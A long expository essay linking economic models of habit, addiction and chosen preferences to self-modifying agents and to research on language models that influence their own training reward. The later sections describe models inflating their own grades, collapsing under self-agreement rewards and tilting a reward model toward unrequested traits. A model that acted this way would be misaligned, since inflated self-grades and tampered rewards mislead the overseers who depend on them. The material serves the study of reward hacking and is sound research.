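Many earlier models of habit, including those of the economist Robert Pollak, leave out this foresight. The consumer buys what she likes best now, her purchases change her tastes, and she then buys according to her new tastes. Day (1986), in *A Note on Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, gives an example in which the share of income a person spends on a good is proportional to the amount she bought last time.

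Suppose the constant is 0.1 and each unit costs 1. With an income of 12, her purchases grow by a fifth each period, and if she starts with one unit, she spends everything on the good from the fourteenth period on. With an income of 8, her purchases shrink by a fifth each period and the habit dies out. Her psychology is the same in both cases. The person who forms the habit thinks, as Day observes, that she is making an improvement at every step, but she need not be better off at the end.

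Her tastes need not settle at all. In another of Day's examples, heavy consumption of a good puts the person off it. If she spends a share s of her income on it this period, she spends a share r·s(1 − s) next period, where r rises with the square of her income. At r = 1.5, her share settles at a third. At r = 3.2, it ends up alternating between about 51% and 80%. Above roughly 3.57, it can fluctuate without repeating. Day suggests, without testing it, that a similar mechanism could produce some drinkers' binges. Von Weizsäcker calls tastes "anti-adaptive" when having something makes it less attractive, and notes that such tastes can make a person's choices cycle.

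Peter Hammond's *Endogenous tastes and stable long-run choice* (1976) examines when such choices converge in general. As Day summarises this line of work, stability is closely related to acyclic choice. With prices and income fixed, a consumer whose choices are acyclic never goes back to an option she has rejected. The person who alternates between 51% and 80% keeps going back, so her choices never settle.

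Even when tastes settle, the resulting choices may not fit any single set of fixed preferences. Pollak's *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* (1976) shows that, in a class of simple demand systems with habits, a utility function fits the long-run choices only if the same choices could also have come from additive short-run tastes, meaning that the utility of each good doesn't depend on how much of the others the person has. This was a counterexample to a conjecture of von Weizsäcker's. Where a long-run utility function does exist, it describes the choices that habit leads to, which aren't necessarily the ones the person wanted to end up making.

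Economists also study people who plan ahead while their tastes change. In another 1976 paper, Hammond gives the example of a potential addict. She would most like to try a drug and then stop, but would rather never try it than go on using it. Once she has tried it, though, she will want to go on. A naive planner intends to stop, tries the drug and becomes addicted. A sophisticated planner predicts that she wouldn't stop, so she never tries it. She reasons like the realistic agent in the theory of self-modification, while the naive planner resembles the ignorant one. However, *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives conditions under which both planners buy the same things even though their tastes change.

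### What smokers and drinkers do

A smoker who looks ahead and learns that cigarettes will cost more next year should cut down now, since smoking today would leave her with a habit that will be expensive to maintain. A myopic smoker would wait until the price went up. Becker and Murphy treat this difference as a major way to tell the two apart.

They also predict that a permanent price change has a bigger effect in the long run than at first, because the stock of habit takes time to adjust, and that this long-run effect tends to be larger for more addictive goods. Stigler and Becker had predicted that a tax on a harmfully addictive good would have a relatively small effect on addicts' use of it. Both papers assume fixed tastes, so that assumption alone evidently doesn't determine how addicts will react to a tax.

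Early evidence suggested that smokers do respond to price. Most estimates in the studies Becker and Murphy cite implied that a 10% price rise cuts smoking by 4 to 5%, and an estimate based on their own model put the long-run cut at about 6%. Even small changes in state liquor taxes had a large effect on deaths from cirrhosis, which come mainly from heavy drinking. The US Surgeon General issued the first report on smoking in 1964. By 1975, cigarette consumption per person was an estimated 34% lower, and the smoking rate among men aged 21 to 24 had fallen by more than a third.

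Becker and Murphy say the fall in smoking "blatantly contradicts" the view that most smokers were myopic. The fall is evidence against the claim that smokers ignore the future entirely. But people who hear that cigarettes cause cancer may quit for many reasons, including their families' disapproval, without carrying out a lifelong plan.

Becker, Grossman and Murphy tested the theory more directly in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (1994). They estimated that a permanent 10% price rise reduces smoking by 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run. They also found that future consumption helps to predict present consumption, as the theory requires.

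The main criticism is that this test finds addiction too easily. Auld and Grootendorst, in *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction* (2004), applied it to national data on foods and found that milk, eggs and oranges also looked rationally addictive. Sales of most goods change slowly, so this year's sales resemble both last year's and next year's whether or not anybody has a habit or a plan. In simulations, Auld and Grootendorst got false signs of rational addiction whenever consumption was strongly correlated from one period to the next. Passing the test with this kind of data is therefore weak evidence of foresight, though cigarettes may still be addictive.

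Measures of ordinary habit also depend heavily on the data. In *Habit Formation in Consumption* (2017), Havranek, Rusnak and Sokolova collected 597 estimates of how far people judge their present spending against their past spending, where 0 means no habit and values near 1 mean very strong habit. The average was 0.6 in studies of whole economies and 0.1 in studies of individual households. Habit may matter much less to the typical household than the national figures suggest, or the smoothness of national totals may make it look stronger than it is.

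Even good evidence that addicts look ahead wouldn't establish that they carry out consistent plans. Gruber and Kőszegi, in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), found that smokers react to tax rises that have been announced but haven't taken effect. They also showed that a smoker with a self-control problem, who anticipates the future but always gives extra weight to the present, would react in much the same way. Unlike Becker and Murphy's smoker, this one might welcome a higher tax.

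Addicts' efforts to restrain themselves are harder to reconcile with rational addiction. Ainslie, in *Dangers of Willpower*, points out that a consistent maximiser never has a reason to buy disulfiram, a drug that makes drinkers ill if they take alcohol, because she has no cause to fear her own later choices. Yet some addicts do limit their future choices in this way, and the woman with the brain stimulator asked others to limit hers. Hammond's sophisticated planner would also have a reason to limit her later choices, since she would get the outcome she wants most if she could bind herself to stop after one try.

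### When a changing taste helps

Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod argue in *Coping with Complexity* (1984) that a change of taste, so far discussed mostly as a danger, can be useful to someone whose model of the world is wrong. In their model, an outcome that surprises the agent shifts its utility function, and such an agent can do better than one whose utility function never changes.

Suppose a factory manager cares only about output and wrongly believes that maintenance has no effect on it, so she does as little maintenance as she can. One month she happens to do more than usual, output is better than she expected, and she starts to enjoy maintenance for its own sake. From then on she does more of it. Her belief is still false, but her new taste partly makes up for the error.

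A realistic agent with the manager's beliefs would refuse this new taste if it could, and so would keep making the mistake. But changing by surprise is also risky. If output rose that month because a supplier had sent better steel, the manager has acquired a taste for something that didn't help.

### Decisions that nobody regrets

Some decisions, such as getting an education or moving from a remote farm to a city, shape a person's tastes all at once. Heifetz and Minelli (2015), in *Aspiration Traps*, doubt that people can foresee how such a decision will change their outlook. They call a decision self-justifying if the person doesn't regret it once her preferences and beliefs have adjusted to it. Looking back, she correctly works out how the alternatives would have changed her opportunities, but she judges them with her current outlook. Hayashi (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach and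 models people who deliberately invest in their own tastes.

In their example, a person divides her time between safe work, which always yields 1 unit of consumption, and risky work, which yields 2 in good times and 0 in bad times. Education raises the risky yield in bad times to 0.1 or 0.33. Good and bad times are equally likely, but her beliefs drift, without her noticing, towards whatever gives the best balance between a cheerful outlook and good results. Her utility is the logarithm of consumption, minus the cost of education.

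| Education | Cost | Her belief that times will be good | Share of time in risky work | Utility as she expects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

Without education, she sees the odds correctly, and by those odds the middle level would add only about 0.001 to her expected utility and cost 0.01, so she is content without it. If she had chosen the middle level, she would believe that good times have a probability of 0.7 and value the education at about 0.022, so she would be content with that choice too. Each choice looks right to her once she has made it, though she feels happier after choosing education. Heifetz and Minelli call the no-education choice an aspiration trap. In a society caught in it, the old would oppose compulsory schooling, but the young would later be grateful for it.

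They also report that she would regret the highest level, even though it makes her happiest, but with the costs they print, she narrowly approves of it. By her beliefs at that level, it is worth about 0.103 more than the middle level and costs 0.10 more. If it cost 0.12 instead of 0.11, she would regret it and still be happier than at the middle level. A person can therefore regret the choice that makes her happiest and be content with one that leaves her less happy.

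Heifetz and Minelli measure happiness in this example by what the person expects, which is questionable because education makes her too optimistic. If we use the true odds instead, the three levels are worth 0, about −0.1 and about −0.3, so she is best off in the trap. We can't tell from her lack of regret which measure is right, because she would also have had no regrets at the middle level.

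## What happens when an agent can choose its outlook?

The person in Heifetz and Minelli's example drifts into a new outlook without noticing. Other people set out to change theirs, for example by taking up meditation to become less competitive or studying for years to join a religion. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) model a person who decides in each period which outlook to hold in the next. Her outlook, which they call a worldview, shapes how she judges her experiences.

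In each period, the agent takes the action that her current outlook ranks highest, then picks her next outlook. She can also hold a mixture of outlooks, and her scores are then a weighted average of theirs. There is no direct penalty for changing, but she can't hold one outlook and act on another. So if she wants to still be going to the office next year, her outlook then must still rank going highest.

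An agent who can choose her outlook will judge next year's life by the outlook she has then, so she needs some way to value that life now. She scores what she will be doing in each later period by both her present outlook and the outlook she will have at that time. She then takes a weighted average of the two scores, with weight λ on her present outlook and 1 − λ on the later one, and discounts later periods as usual. Bernheim and colleagues call the underlying trait mindset flexibility, and a person with a low λ is flexible.

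### A worked example

Suppose a lawyer can keep a demanding job or leave it for a simple life in the country. With an ambitious outlook, the job scores 6 and country life scores 1. With an easygoing outlook, the job scores 4 and country life scores 10.

If she is wholly ambitious and stays that way, each period is worth 6 to her. If she becomes easygoing and leaves, each period is worth λ × 1 + (1 − λ) × 10, or 10 − 9λ. She therefore changes only if λ is below 4/9. With λ = 0.8, each period would be worth 2.8 if she changed, which is less than 6, so she remains an ambitious lawyer.

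Suppose she starts out 60% ambitious, still with λ = 0.8. She values the job at 5.2 and the country at 4.6, so she goes to work today. If she then becomes fully ambitious and keeps the job, each later period is worth 0.8 × 5.2 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.36. If she becomes easygoing and leaves, each is worth 0.8 × 4.6 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.68. So she leaves, although she would keep the job if her outlook could not change. She becomes fully ambitious only if she starts out more than 7/11, or about 64%, ambitious.

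Proposition 1 covers cases like this one, where the best action under each outlook is more enjoyable under that outlook than under the other. The person moves to one of the two pure outlooks in a single step and stays there, as Bernheim and colleagues prove in their online appendix. Once she knows which action she will take, she enjoys it most under one of the pure outlooks, and her present opinion of the action is the same whichever outlook she chooses. A mixed outlook is therefore never her best choice. Two lawyers who start out 63% and 65% ambitious will end up with opposite outlooks and different lives.

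### When an outlook lasts

Proposition 2 extends this to any number of outlooks. An outlook lasts if its favourite action is worth more under it than under any rival, provided that λ is high enough. The ambitious outlook meets the first condition because the job is worth 6 under it and only 4 under the easygoing outlook. To meet the second, λ must be above 4/9.

The condition about rivals matters because a person can change her outlook without changing what she does. Suppose the job scores 8 instead of 4 on the easygoing outlook, perhaps because an easygoing lawyer worries less about her cases. The country still scores higher on that outlook, at 10. The lawyer can cut the weight on her ambitious outlook to 2/7. At that weight the job and the country both score about 7.4, so she can keep the job and enjoy it more. She loses nothing by her present standards, because she will be doing the same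 work. If λ is even slightly below 1, she has a reason to make the change.

But she won't stay there. With λ = 0.8, her later self at 2/7 would value another period in the job at 7.4 and a move to the country as a wholly easygoing person at 0.8 × 7.4 + 0.2 × 10, or about 7.9, so she would leave. The ambitious lawyer foresees this and doesn't go as far as 2/7, because a more ambitious later self will stay in the job longer.

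Under Proposition 3, an outlook that scores everything higher always wins in the end, whatever the values of λ and the discount factor, as long as both lie strictly between 0 and 1. Solving the recursive formula in the proof for a lawyer who starts out wholly ambitious gives these paths:

| λ | Discount factor | Weight on ambition after the first step | Period in which she leaves the job |
|---|---|---|---|
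| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 9th |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 51st |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.29 | 112th |

In the middle case, her weight on ambition falls from 1 to 0.39 at once and then barely moves for almost fifty periods. In the last three steps, it falls to 0.38, 0.29 and 0. Someone watching only her behaviour would see a steady career and then a sudden resignation, although most of the change in her outlook happened at the start.

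More patience delays her departure because she cares more about a distant loss. A higher λ also delays her departure but doesn't protect her ambition. The lawyer with λ = 0.99 gives up more of her ambition in the first step than the one with λ = 0.8. Since her successors will be less willing to leave the job, she can safely come closer to the point where she would leave.

A stable outlook can become unstable when a new one becomes available. In the original example, the easygoing outlook gives the job a value of only 4, and the lawyer with λ = 0.8 stays ambitious. If a third outlook that gives the job 7 and the country 8 is added, then by Proposition 6 there is an equilibrium in which she mixes ambition with this middle outlook and becomes wholly easygoing in steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, this takes about sixty periods. She never adopts the middle outlook outright, but it lets her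 enjoy the job more, which the easygoing outlook did not.

### Choosing to be rigid

In Proposition 7, the person chooses her own λ for the next period, up to some maximum below 1. Stubbornness can help her resist an outlook that scores everything higher. If she picks a next outlook that strictly prefers the job, she also picks the highest λ available, because a rigid future self will keep the job for longer. A person who still values her old way of life may therefore make herself dogmatic on purpose, even if she is fairly flexible now.

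This is like a drinker keeping no alcohol at home, except that the lawyer restricts how her later self will judge her options rather than the options themselves. It also fails eventually, because the easygoing outlook still wins as long as the maximum is below 1.

### A person who expects each change to be the last

So far the lawyer has correctly predicted what her later selves will do. Proposition 4 is about a naive person, who thinks she can pick an outlook and keep it permanently. She compares the available outlooks, adopts the best one, and then repeats the comparison from her new outlook.

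Suppose there are three outlooks and three ways to live, with λ = 0.5:

| Outlook | Full-time job | Part-time job | Country life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Balanced | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Easygoing | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Suppose an ambitious person values each life by averaging the rating she gives it now and the rating she would give it after adopting the outlook that goes with it. She values a balanced, part-time life at 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5, her current life at 6, and an easygoing life in the country at 5. She would refuse the country life, but she chooses the part-time one and becomes balanced. She then values country life at 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.5 and part-time work at only 8, so she moves to the country, which she would have refused to do at the start.

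With a discount factor of 0.9, a person with foresight who could hold only one outlook at a time would not take the first step. Taking it would give her 6.5 for one period and 5 in every later period, a discounted average of 5.15, which is less than 6.

Day's consumer could alternate between high and low consumption forever, but the naive person in this model can't keep cycling between actions. Bernheim and colleagues show that she changes to a new action only if her new self will enjoy it more than her present self enjoys the old one. With a finite number of actions, she must eventually stop changing. Her satisfaction with her life rises at every change, which makes her predictable in one respect. By the ambitious outlook's standards, though, the value of her life has fallen from 6 to 0.

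### From keeping a goal to chasing satisfaction

Bernheim and colleagues write about people, but we can infer from the two models that λ also connects two of the artificial agents in the theory of self-modification. With λ = 1, the lawyer judges every future by her present outlook and correctly predicts how she will act, as the realistic agent does. With λ = 0, she judges each period by the outlook she will have then, as the hedonistic agent does.

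The lawyer's numbers match those of the chess program that could set its utility function to 1: 6 for keeping the function, and 1 or 10 for changing it, as scored by the old function or the new one. Intermediate values of λ fill in the range between the two agents:

| λ | Value of keeping the function | Value of setting it to 1 | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (realistic) | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |
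| 0.8 | 6 | 2.8 | Keeps it |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | Keeps it |
| 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 | Sets it to 1 |
| 0 (hedonistic) | 6 | 10 | Sets it to 1 |

Goal preservation looks fairly robust when the program can choose only between the two functions in the table, because it could give more than half the weight to its future satisfaction and still keep its original function. Suppose it could also install a blend of 90% constant function and 10% original. The constant part gives every game the maximum score, so it doesn't affect which moves rank highest, and the program would still play honestly. It would now score that play at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6.

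The realistic agent is indifferent between the blend and the original because both lead to the same play. An agent with any λ below 1 prefers the blend, and would prefer one with even less of the original. The program could continue to play well with almost nothing left of its first goal. But if only a thousandth remained, careless play would reduce the value it assigns to the outcome by 0.005 instead of 5. An agent with the permitted error of 0.01 from Tětek and colleagues' example could then stop trying altogether.

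### Choosing what to believe

An outlook includes beliefs as well as tastes, and some economists think people choose beliefs partly for comfort. Someone who expects to do well in an exam feels better in the weeks before it, a benefit economists call anticipatory utility, but she may study too little. In Brunnermeier and Parker's 2005 model, a person makes this trade-off once, at the start, and then acts on the beliefs she chose.

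In *Updating Priors*, Koster, Kaufmann and Kőszegi (2023) let an agent choose her outlook again every period. Each time, she thinks it is the first and only time. She treats the belief she picked in the previous period as true, updates it correctly on new evidence, and then adjusts the result upwards again.

A simplified calculation, which is not their model, shows why the repetition matters. Suppose she raises her estimate of her future earnings by 6 units every year, and each year's evidence then removes a fifth of her error. She is 4.8 units too high after the first year, but her error eventually settles at 24 units, since 0.8 × (24 + 6) = 24. But people who think they know a lot give less weight to each new piece of evidence. If the evidence removes half of the error in the second year, a third in the third and so on, the error grows by about 3 units a year without limit.

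Koster and colleagues found counterparts to both patterns. An anxious person picks beliefs that are too precise, because certainty relieves her worry about what will happen. She becomes dogmatic and stops learning but keeps adjusting her beliefs upwards, so her optimism has no limit and her decisions become extremely bad. A less anxious person distorts her beliefs more at first but leaves them vague, so later evidence can still change them. Her optimism settles where each upward adjustment offsets what she has just learned.

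A later version, *The Dynamics of Chosen Beliefs* (2024), argues that the evidence on motivated reasoning (reasoning towards a conclusion one would like to be true) can only be explained if people are somewhat naive about how they distorted their beliefs in the past. This is plausible, because a person who remembered making her forecast rosier would presumably correct for it. In this version, naive people have fragile optimism and lasting insecurity about the important parts of their lives, and dogmatic optimism about the less important parts. They may also repeatedly put off receiving information without ever deciding to avoid it for good.

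Naivety matters more here than in the lawyer's case. Even full foresight could only slow the change in her outlook when everything scored higher under one outlook. Here, people who understood how they had formed their beliefs could undo the distortion whenever they liked, though they would feel worse.

Other models give different paths. In *Dynamic beliefs*, Macera adds the disappointment a person feels when the result falls short of her hopes. If the prize is large enough, her optimism therefore fades as the date of the result approaches, which Macera reports is consistent with the evidence. Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker also allow beliefs to be inconsistent over time, and include a trade-off between optimism and the need to act well. With so many possible motives, a theorist can produce almost any path. The economist John Leahy warns in lecture slides that, without constraints,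 one can justify any choice of belief by saying that it makes the person happy.

### Do people change their outlook this way?

The same warning applies to the theory of chosen preferences. Nobody can observe λ or the outlooks available to a person, so an economist can use the theory to explain many changes in preferences after the fact. The theory is more useful where it predicts something that other theories don't.

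There is some direct evidence that people fit their views to what they are about to do. In a field experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic, Marco Islam and Christoph Drobner randomly varied how much people stood to gain from visiting a café. Those with more to gain went more often and played down the risk. Because the incentive was random, it can't have reflected any real difference in how dangerous the cafés were. The lawyer does much the same when she picks the outlook that best suits the life she expects to lead. But the experiment only measured how people judged one risk, and changing a worldview is a much bigger step.

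Surroundings also have a strong influence on outlook. Hoff and Stiglitz (2015), in *Striving for Balance in Economics*, argue that people's preferences and ways of thinking depend on the social settings they are used to and the culture they have absorbed. One of Bernheim and colleagues' extensions can produce a similar effect. Suppose the lawyer experiences some country life whatever she does, perhaps because her friends have all moved there and talk about it constantly. In the original example, the ambitious outlook is stable because an ambitious person enjoys the job more. But an easygoing person enjoys the friends' stories more, by 9 points per unit. Once the lawyer's exposure to country life exceeds 2/9 of a unit, the easygoing outlook is more pleasant even if she still goes to the office, so the ambitious outlook is no longer stable.

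The theory's clearest policy prediction is that a temporary restriction can have permanent effects. Suppose the law bars our ambitious lawyer from practising for a fixed number of periods, with λ = 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.9. If the ban is short, she may keep her ambition and wait. The inequality in the proof implies that a ban of 13 periods or more makes her give up her ambition at once, and she won't return to practice when the ban ends. A tax or subsidy large enough to determine what she does works the same way. If nobody knows when the restriction will end, people's outlooks can instead shift in steps, and their final outlooks depend on how long the restriction lasts.

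Indian village councils offer a partial test. The law reserved the post of chief councillor for women in randomly selected villages, and Lori Beaman and colleagues studied the results in *Powerful Women* (2009). In villages that had been required to have a woman chief in the previous two elections, women were more likely to stand for and win council seats afterwards. Exposure to a woman chief also weakened villagers' stereotypes about gender roles. The theory predicts such a lasting effect from a temporary rule. However, the villagers had seen women do the job and may have learned from that, so their change of view doesn't establish that anyone chose an outlook because it would be more comfortable to live with.

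Attitudes to risk may give some support. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that standard theory can't easily explain why people refuse small gambles. Under that theory, someone who always turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 would also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all, which few people would do. In the last proposition of the appendix, changing one's outlook has a fixed cost. A small win or loss doesn't justify that cost, so the person judges small gambles by her present outlook. She expects to adapt after a very large win or loss, so she is less cautious about large gambles. The lower her λ, the less cautious she is. This fits the pattern of people refusing small gambles but accepting some large ones, although economists have other explanations, such as a special dislike of losses.

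Many people don't seem to choose their outlook at all, which is evidence against the theory. In the 2026 Behavioral Economics Guide, Ulrike Malmendier describes central bankers whose outlook came from what they had lived through, and data did not override it. They had every reason to form accurate views and plenty of help. A λ close to 1 could describe them, but it wouldn't explain why their experiences gave them one outlook and not another. In Dietrich and List's account, which doesn't involve choice, people care about certain properties of their options, such as whether food is healthy or a job is prestigious, and their preferences change when a property becomes salient or stops being so. *Networks of Beliefs* puts more emphasis on other people, proposing that a person's beliefs respond to what she thinks others believe, even if she is wrong.

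Outlooks can also change suddenly without anyone intending it. In *Fragile Self-Esteem* (2022), Kőszegi, Loewenstein and Murooka model a person who judges herself by the memories that come to mind. When she feels good about herself, she remembers her successes, and when she feels bad, she remembers her failures. Like the ambitious and easygoing outlooks, both self-views can sustain themselves, so she may swing from one to the other even though her abilities haven't changed. But she can't simply choose the pleasant one. She can only avoid situations that might destroy it, and she may make worse decisions as a result.

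Testing how much expectations matter would help distinguish these accounts. Two groups might have lived under the same restriction for the same time, with one expecting it to end next month and the other expecting it to last for decades. If people choose their outlooks with the future in mind, the two groups should think differently. If outlooks are instead shaped by experience, salience or company, the expected end date should matter much less.

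## What have trained models done when they could influence their own reward?

A language model in training doesn't compare possible futures before it changes, as the lawyer and the chess program do. But if its output helps set the reward, training can reinforce itself, much as a habit does. Researchers have tested this with models that grade their own answers, models that earn reward by agreeing with themselves, and models whose answers shape the data behind the reward.

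### A model that grades its own answers

Africa and Ting found that models that graded their own work came to grade it too generously. They start from a proof that an agent gets more reward by controlling its grade than by doing the task. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, one action always brings a reward of 1, and honest work brings at most r on average, where r is below 1. With a discount factor of γ, an agent that takes the controlling action at every step gets 1/(1 − γ), the maximum possible. An agent that works honestly for one step and then does the best it can gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by at least 1 − r.

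With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.6, the first agent gets 10 and the second at most 9.6. The difference doesn't depend on the discount factor, so an impatient agent has as much reason to control the grade as a patient one.

The proof describes the best policy but doesn't establish that a learning algorithm will find it. The proof is also consistent with a model doing the task honestly. A self-grading model produces an answer and a grade together, and full marks bring the same reward whether the answer is right or wrong, so the model has no incentive to do the task either well or badly.

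Africa and Ting trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. A standard formula scored each summary by its overlap with a reference text. Each run cycled through 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? |
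|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside grade |
| Honest | Yes | An outside grade |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

When Llama's own grade set the reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under outside grading, accuracy was about 0.20. (Overlap scores of this kind are usually well below 1 even for good summaries.)

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same prompts and differ only in whether the model's grade of its own answer sets its reward. On summaries, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so tying the grade to the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92 gap. The other 0.55 may not be pure overconfidence, because the algorithm also trains the text of the ignored grade, which makes any grade that happens to accompany a good answer more probable.

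Inflation was much smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that manipulation is more attractive when a task is ambiguous. Part of the difference may also come from a ceiling on inflation, since a model that is right 80% of the time can't overstate its accuracy by more than 0.2. When the grades didn't count, they were about right or slightly too low on both film reviews and arithmetic.

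Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward, but accuracy earned no reward in this condition. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do the sums and training did not discourage correct answers.

The experiment can't show what a much larger model would do. Such a model might resist inflating its grades, or inflate them more subtly. The models tested only had to write a high number where the prompt asked for one, which is about the easiest form of wireheading possible. The design also doesn't test whether a model would inflate a grade that has no effect on its reward if it expected people to use that grade to decide whether to deploy it.

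### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A model that grades itself can easily inflate its grade because it can write any number. A less direct method has the model answer the same question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards every attempt that matches it. This often works at first because answers a model reaches repeatedly are more likely to be right.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this method to train a model specialised in mathematics, with 32 attempts per problem. With two of the three training sets, the model did about as well on new problems as one trained with the true answers. With the third, DAPO, which has about 17,000 competition problems, the model improved for 400 to 600 steps, and then its accuracy fell sharply while the reward jumped. By the end, it was producing near-random text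 followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can get full reward by always giving the same answer, without solving anything. Shafayat and colleagues could keep the model from collapsing into this behavior by stopping training early, but they needed a small set of problems with known answers to choose when to stop.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the early gains and the later losses by the same process, which they call sharpening. In their idealised version, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor. If the factor is 3 and the model starts by giving the majority answer 40% of the time, it gives that answer 67% of the time after one round, 86% after two and 95% after three. Real updates move the model only part of that distance, but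 as long as the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 1 whether it is right or wrong.

To see this in individual problems, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using confidence instead of votes as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already leaned towards. In the other three, it changed whether the answer was correct.

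They also tried five such rewards on a larger scale, and almost every setting eventually made the model worse. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because a repeated word is easy to predict. With majority voting, the model declined more slowly, but even the most stable version collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

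Results depend heavily on the starting model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that majority voting helped only models with extra training in mathematics. A general model of the same family improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. A Llama model that had gained nothing from majority voting benefited from it after training on solutions with the reasoning written out. Rewarding models for their own certainty led to collapse in every setting.

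Self-assessment can be more reliable when checking an answer is easier than finding one. In a study by He and colleagues, models had to write an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, and the same model judged whether each expression was right. Its judgements became less accurate around step 200, which the researchers attribute to the model exploiting its own checks, but then recovered while its true performance kept rising. By contrast, the model had no simple way to check the summaries in Africa and Ting's study.

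Developers have proposed several safeguards for voting, such as comparing answers to reworded questions or stepping in when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports that these safeguards make models less likely to confirm their existing mistakes, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

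### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

Majority-vote training can become less stable with more data. He et al. trained a model this way for 600 steps on problem sets of different sizes. It stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, even though it saw each of the 32 problems 600 times, but collapsed with 512 or more.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a simple mathematical model. Each problem has two possible answers and its own adjustable parameter. All the problems also share one parameter, which represents anything that shifts every answer the same way, such as a preference for a particular number. With N problems, each separate parameter gets only 1/N of the training signal, so the answers take N times as long to become firm. The shared parameter gets the signal from every problem, so it grows at the same rate regardless of N.

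While the model is still unsure of its answers, a small shared shift makes more problems vote the same way, and those votes strengthen the shift. With three attempts per problem, this goes on until the model gives its favourite answers about 79% of the time. A larger set of problems keeps the model unsure for longer, so the shift has more time to grow. Ding estimates the number of problems at which collapse begins as

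N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² G)

where δ is the size of the random shift at the start, λ is how strongly the shared parameter moves each answer, and G falls as the model's initial confidence rises. To illustrate, let δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1. If the model starts out giving its favourite answers 60% of the time, collapse begins at about 660 problems. At 70%, it takes about 3,400, and above 79% a small shift dies out however many problems there are.

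Ding tested the idea on a small neural network. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again. Measurements taken before training ranked the runs by risk fairly well but underestimated how often they would collapse, partly because problems' influence on one another changes during training. A real network that starts out confident can therefore still collapse.

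Shared directions also help explain why wrong votes do so little harm early on. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that when a batch is large, a problem's own vote accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The rest comes from the other problems in the batch. The update from the whole batch still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of the 76 problems with a wrong majority answer.

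Errors cancel out if they point in different directions and add up if they point in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues compared the average update under several rewards with the update the true answers would give. In the table, 1 means the two updates point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

| Reward | Share of responses wrongly rewarded | Agreement with the true update |
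|---|---|---|
| True reward, flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| True reward, flipped by a rule about length | 20% | 0.29 |
| True reward, flipped by a rule about length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

(The 1.01 is estimation error.) A rule that favours short wrong answers and penalises long right ones pushes the model toward short answers on every problem, so it does far more damage than the same number of random mistakes.

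This also helps explain a surprising result from He and colleagues. They trained a model on 32 problems, and the majority answer was wrong for almost all of them. The model became more confident in those wrong answers, yet it got better at other competition problems.

Training with voting and training with the true answers gave different results, even though they agreed well at each step. After 20 steps, the majority answer of Wilson and colleagues' model was correct on 77.2% of test problems with voting and 84.5% with the true answers, up from 74.7% before training. The errors at successive steps also tended slightly in the same direction, and they built up a little faster than random errors would. The runs were too short to test whether this slow build-up eventually leads to the collapse that Ding describes.

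### Answers that shape what people seem to prefer

Companies commonly train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes several answers to a question, and people say which they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and then supplies the reward. People can only compare what the model has written, and their choices don't record their reasons. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that a model's answers can therefore shift its reward towards something nobody asked for.

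Researchers deliberately trained a model so that, on some prompts, its good answers tended to mention "AI" and its poor ones didn't. GPT-4.1, another language model, then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness in place of human judges. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without "AI" higher 79% of the time. But because the better answers usually contained the word, 41% of the resulting pairs had "AI" only in the preferred answer, and 0.1% had it only in the rejected one. A survey of people gave a similar split, 36% to 1.3%.

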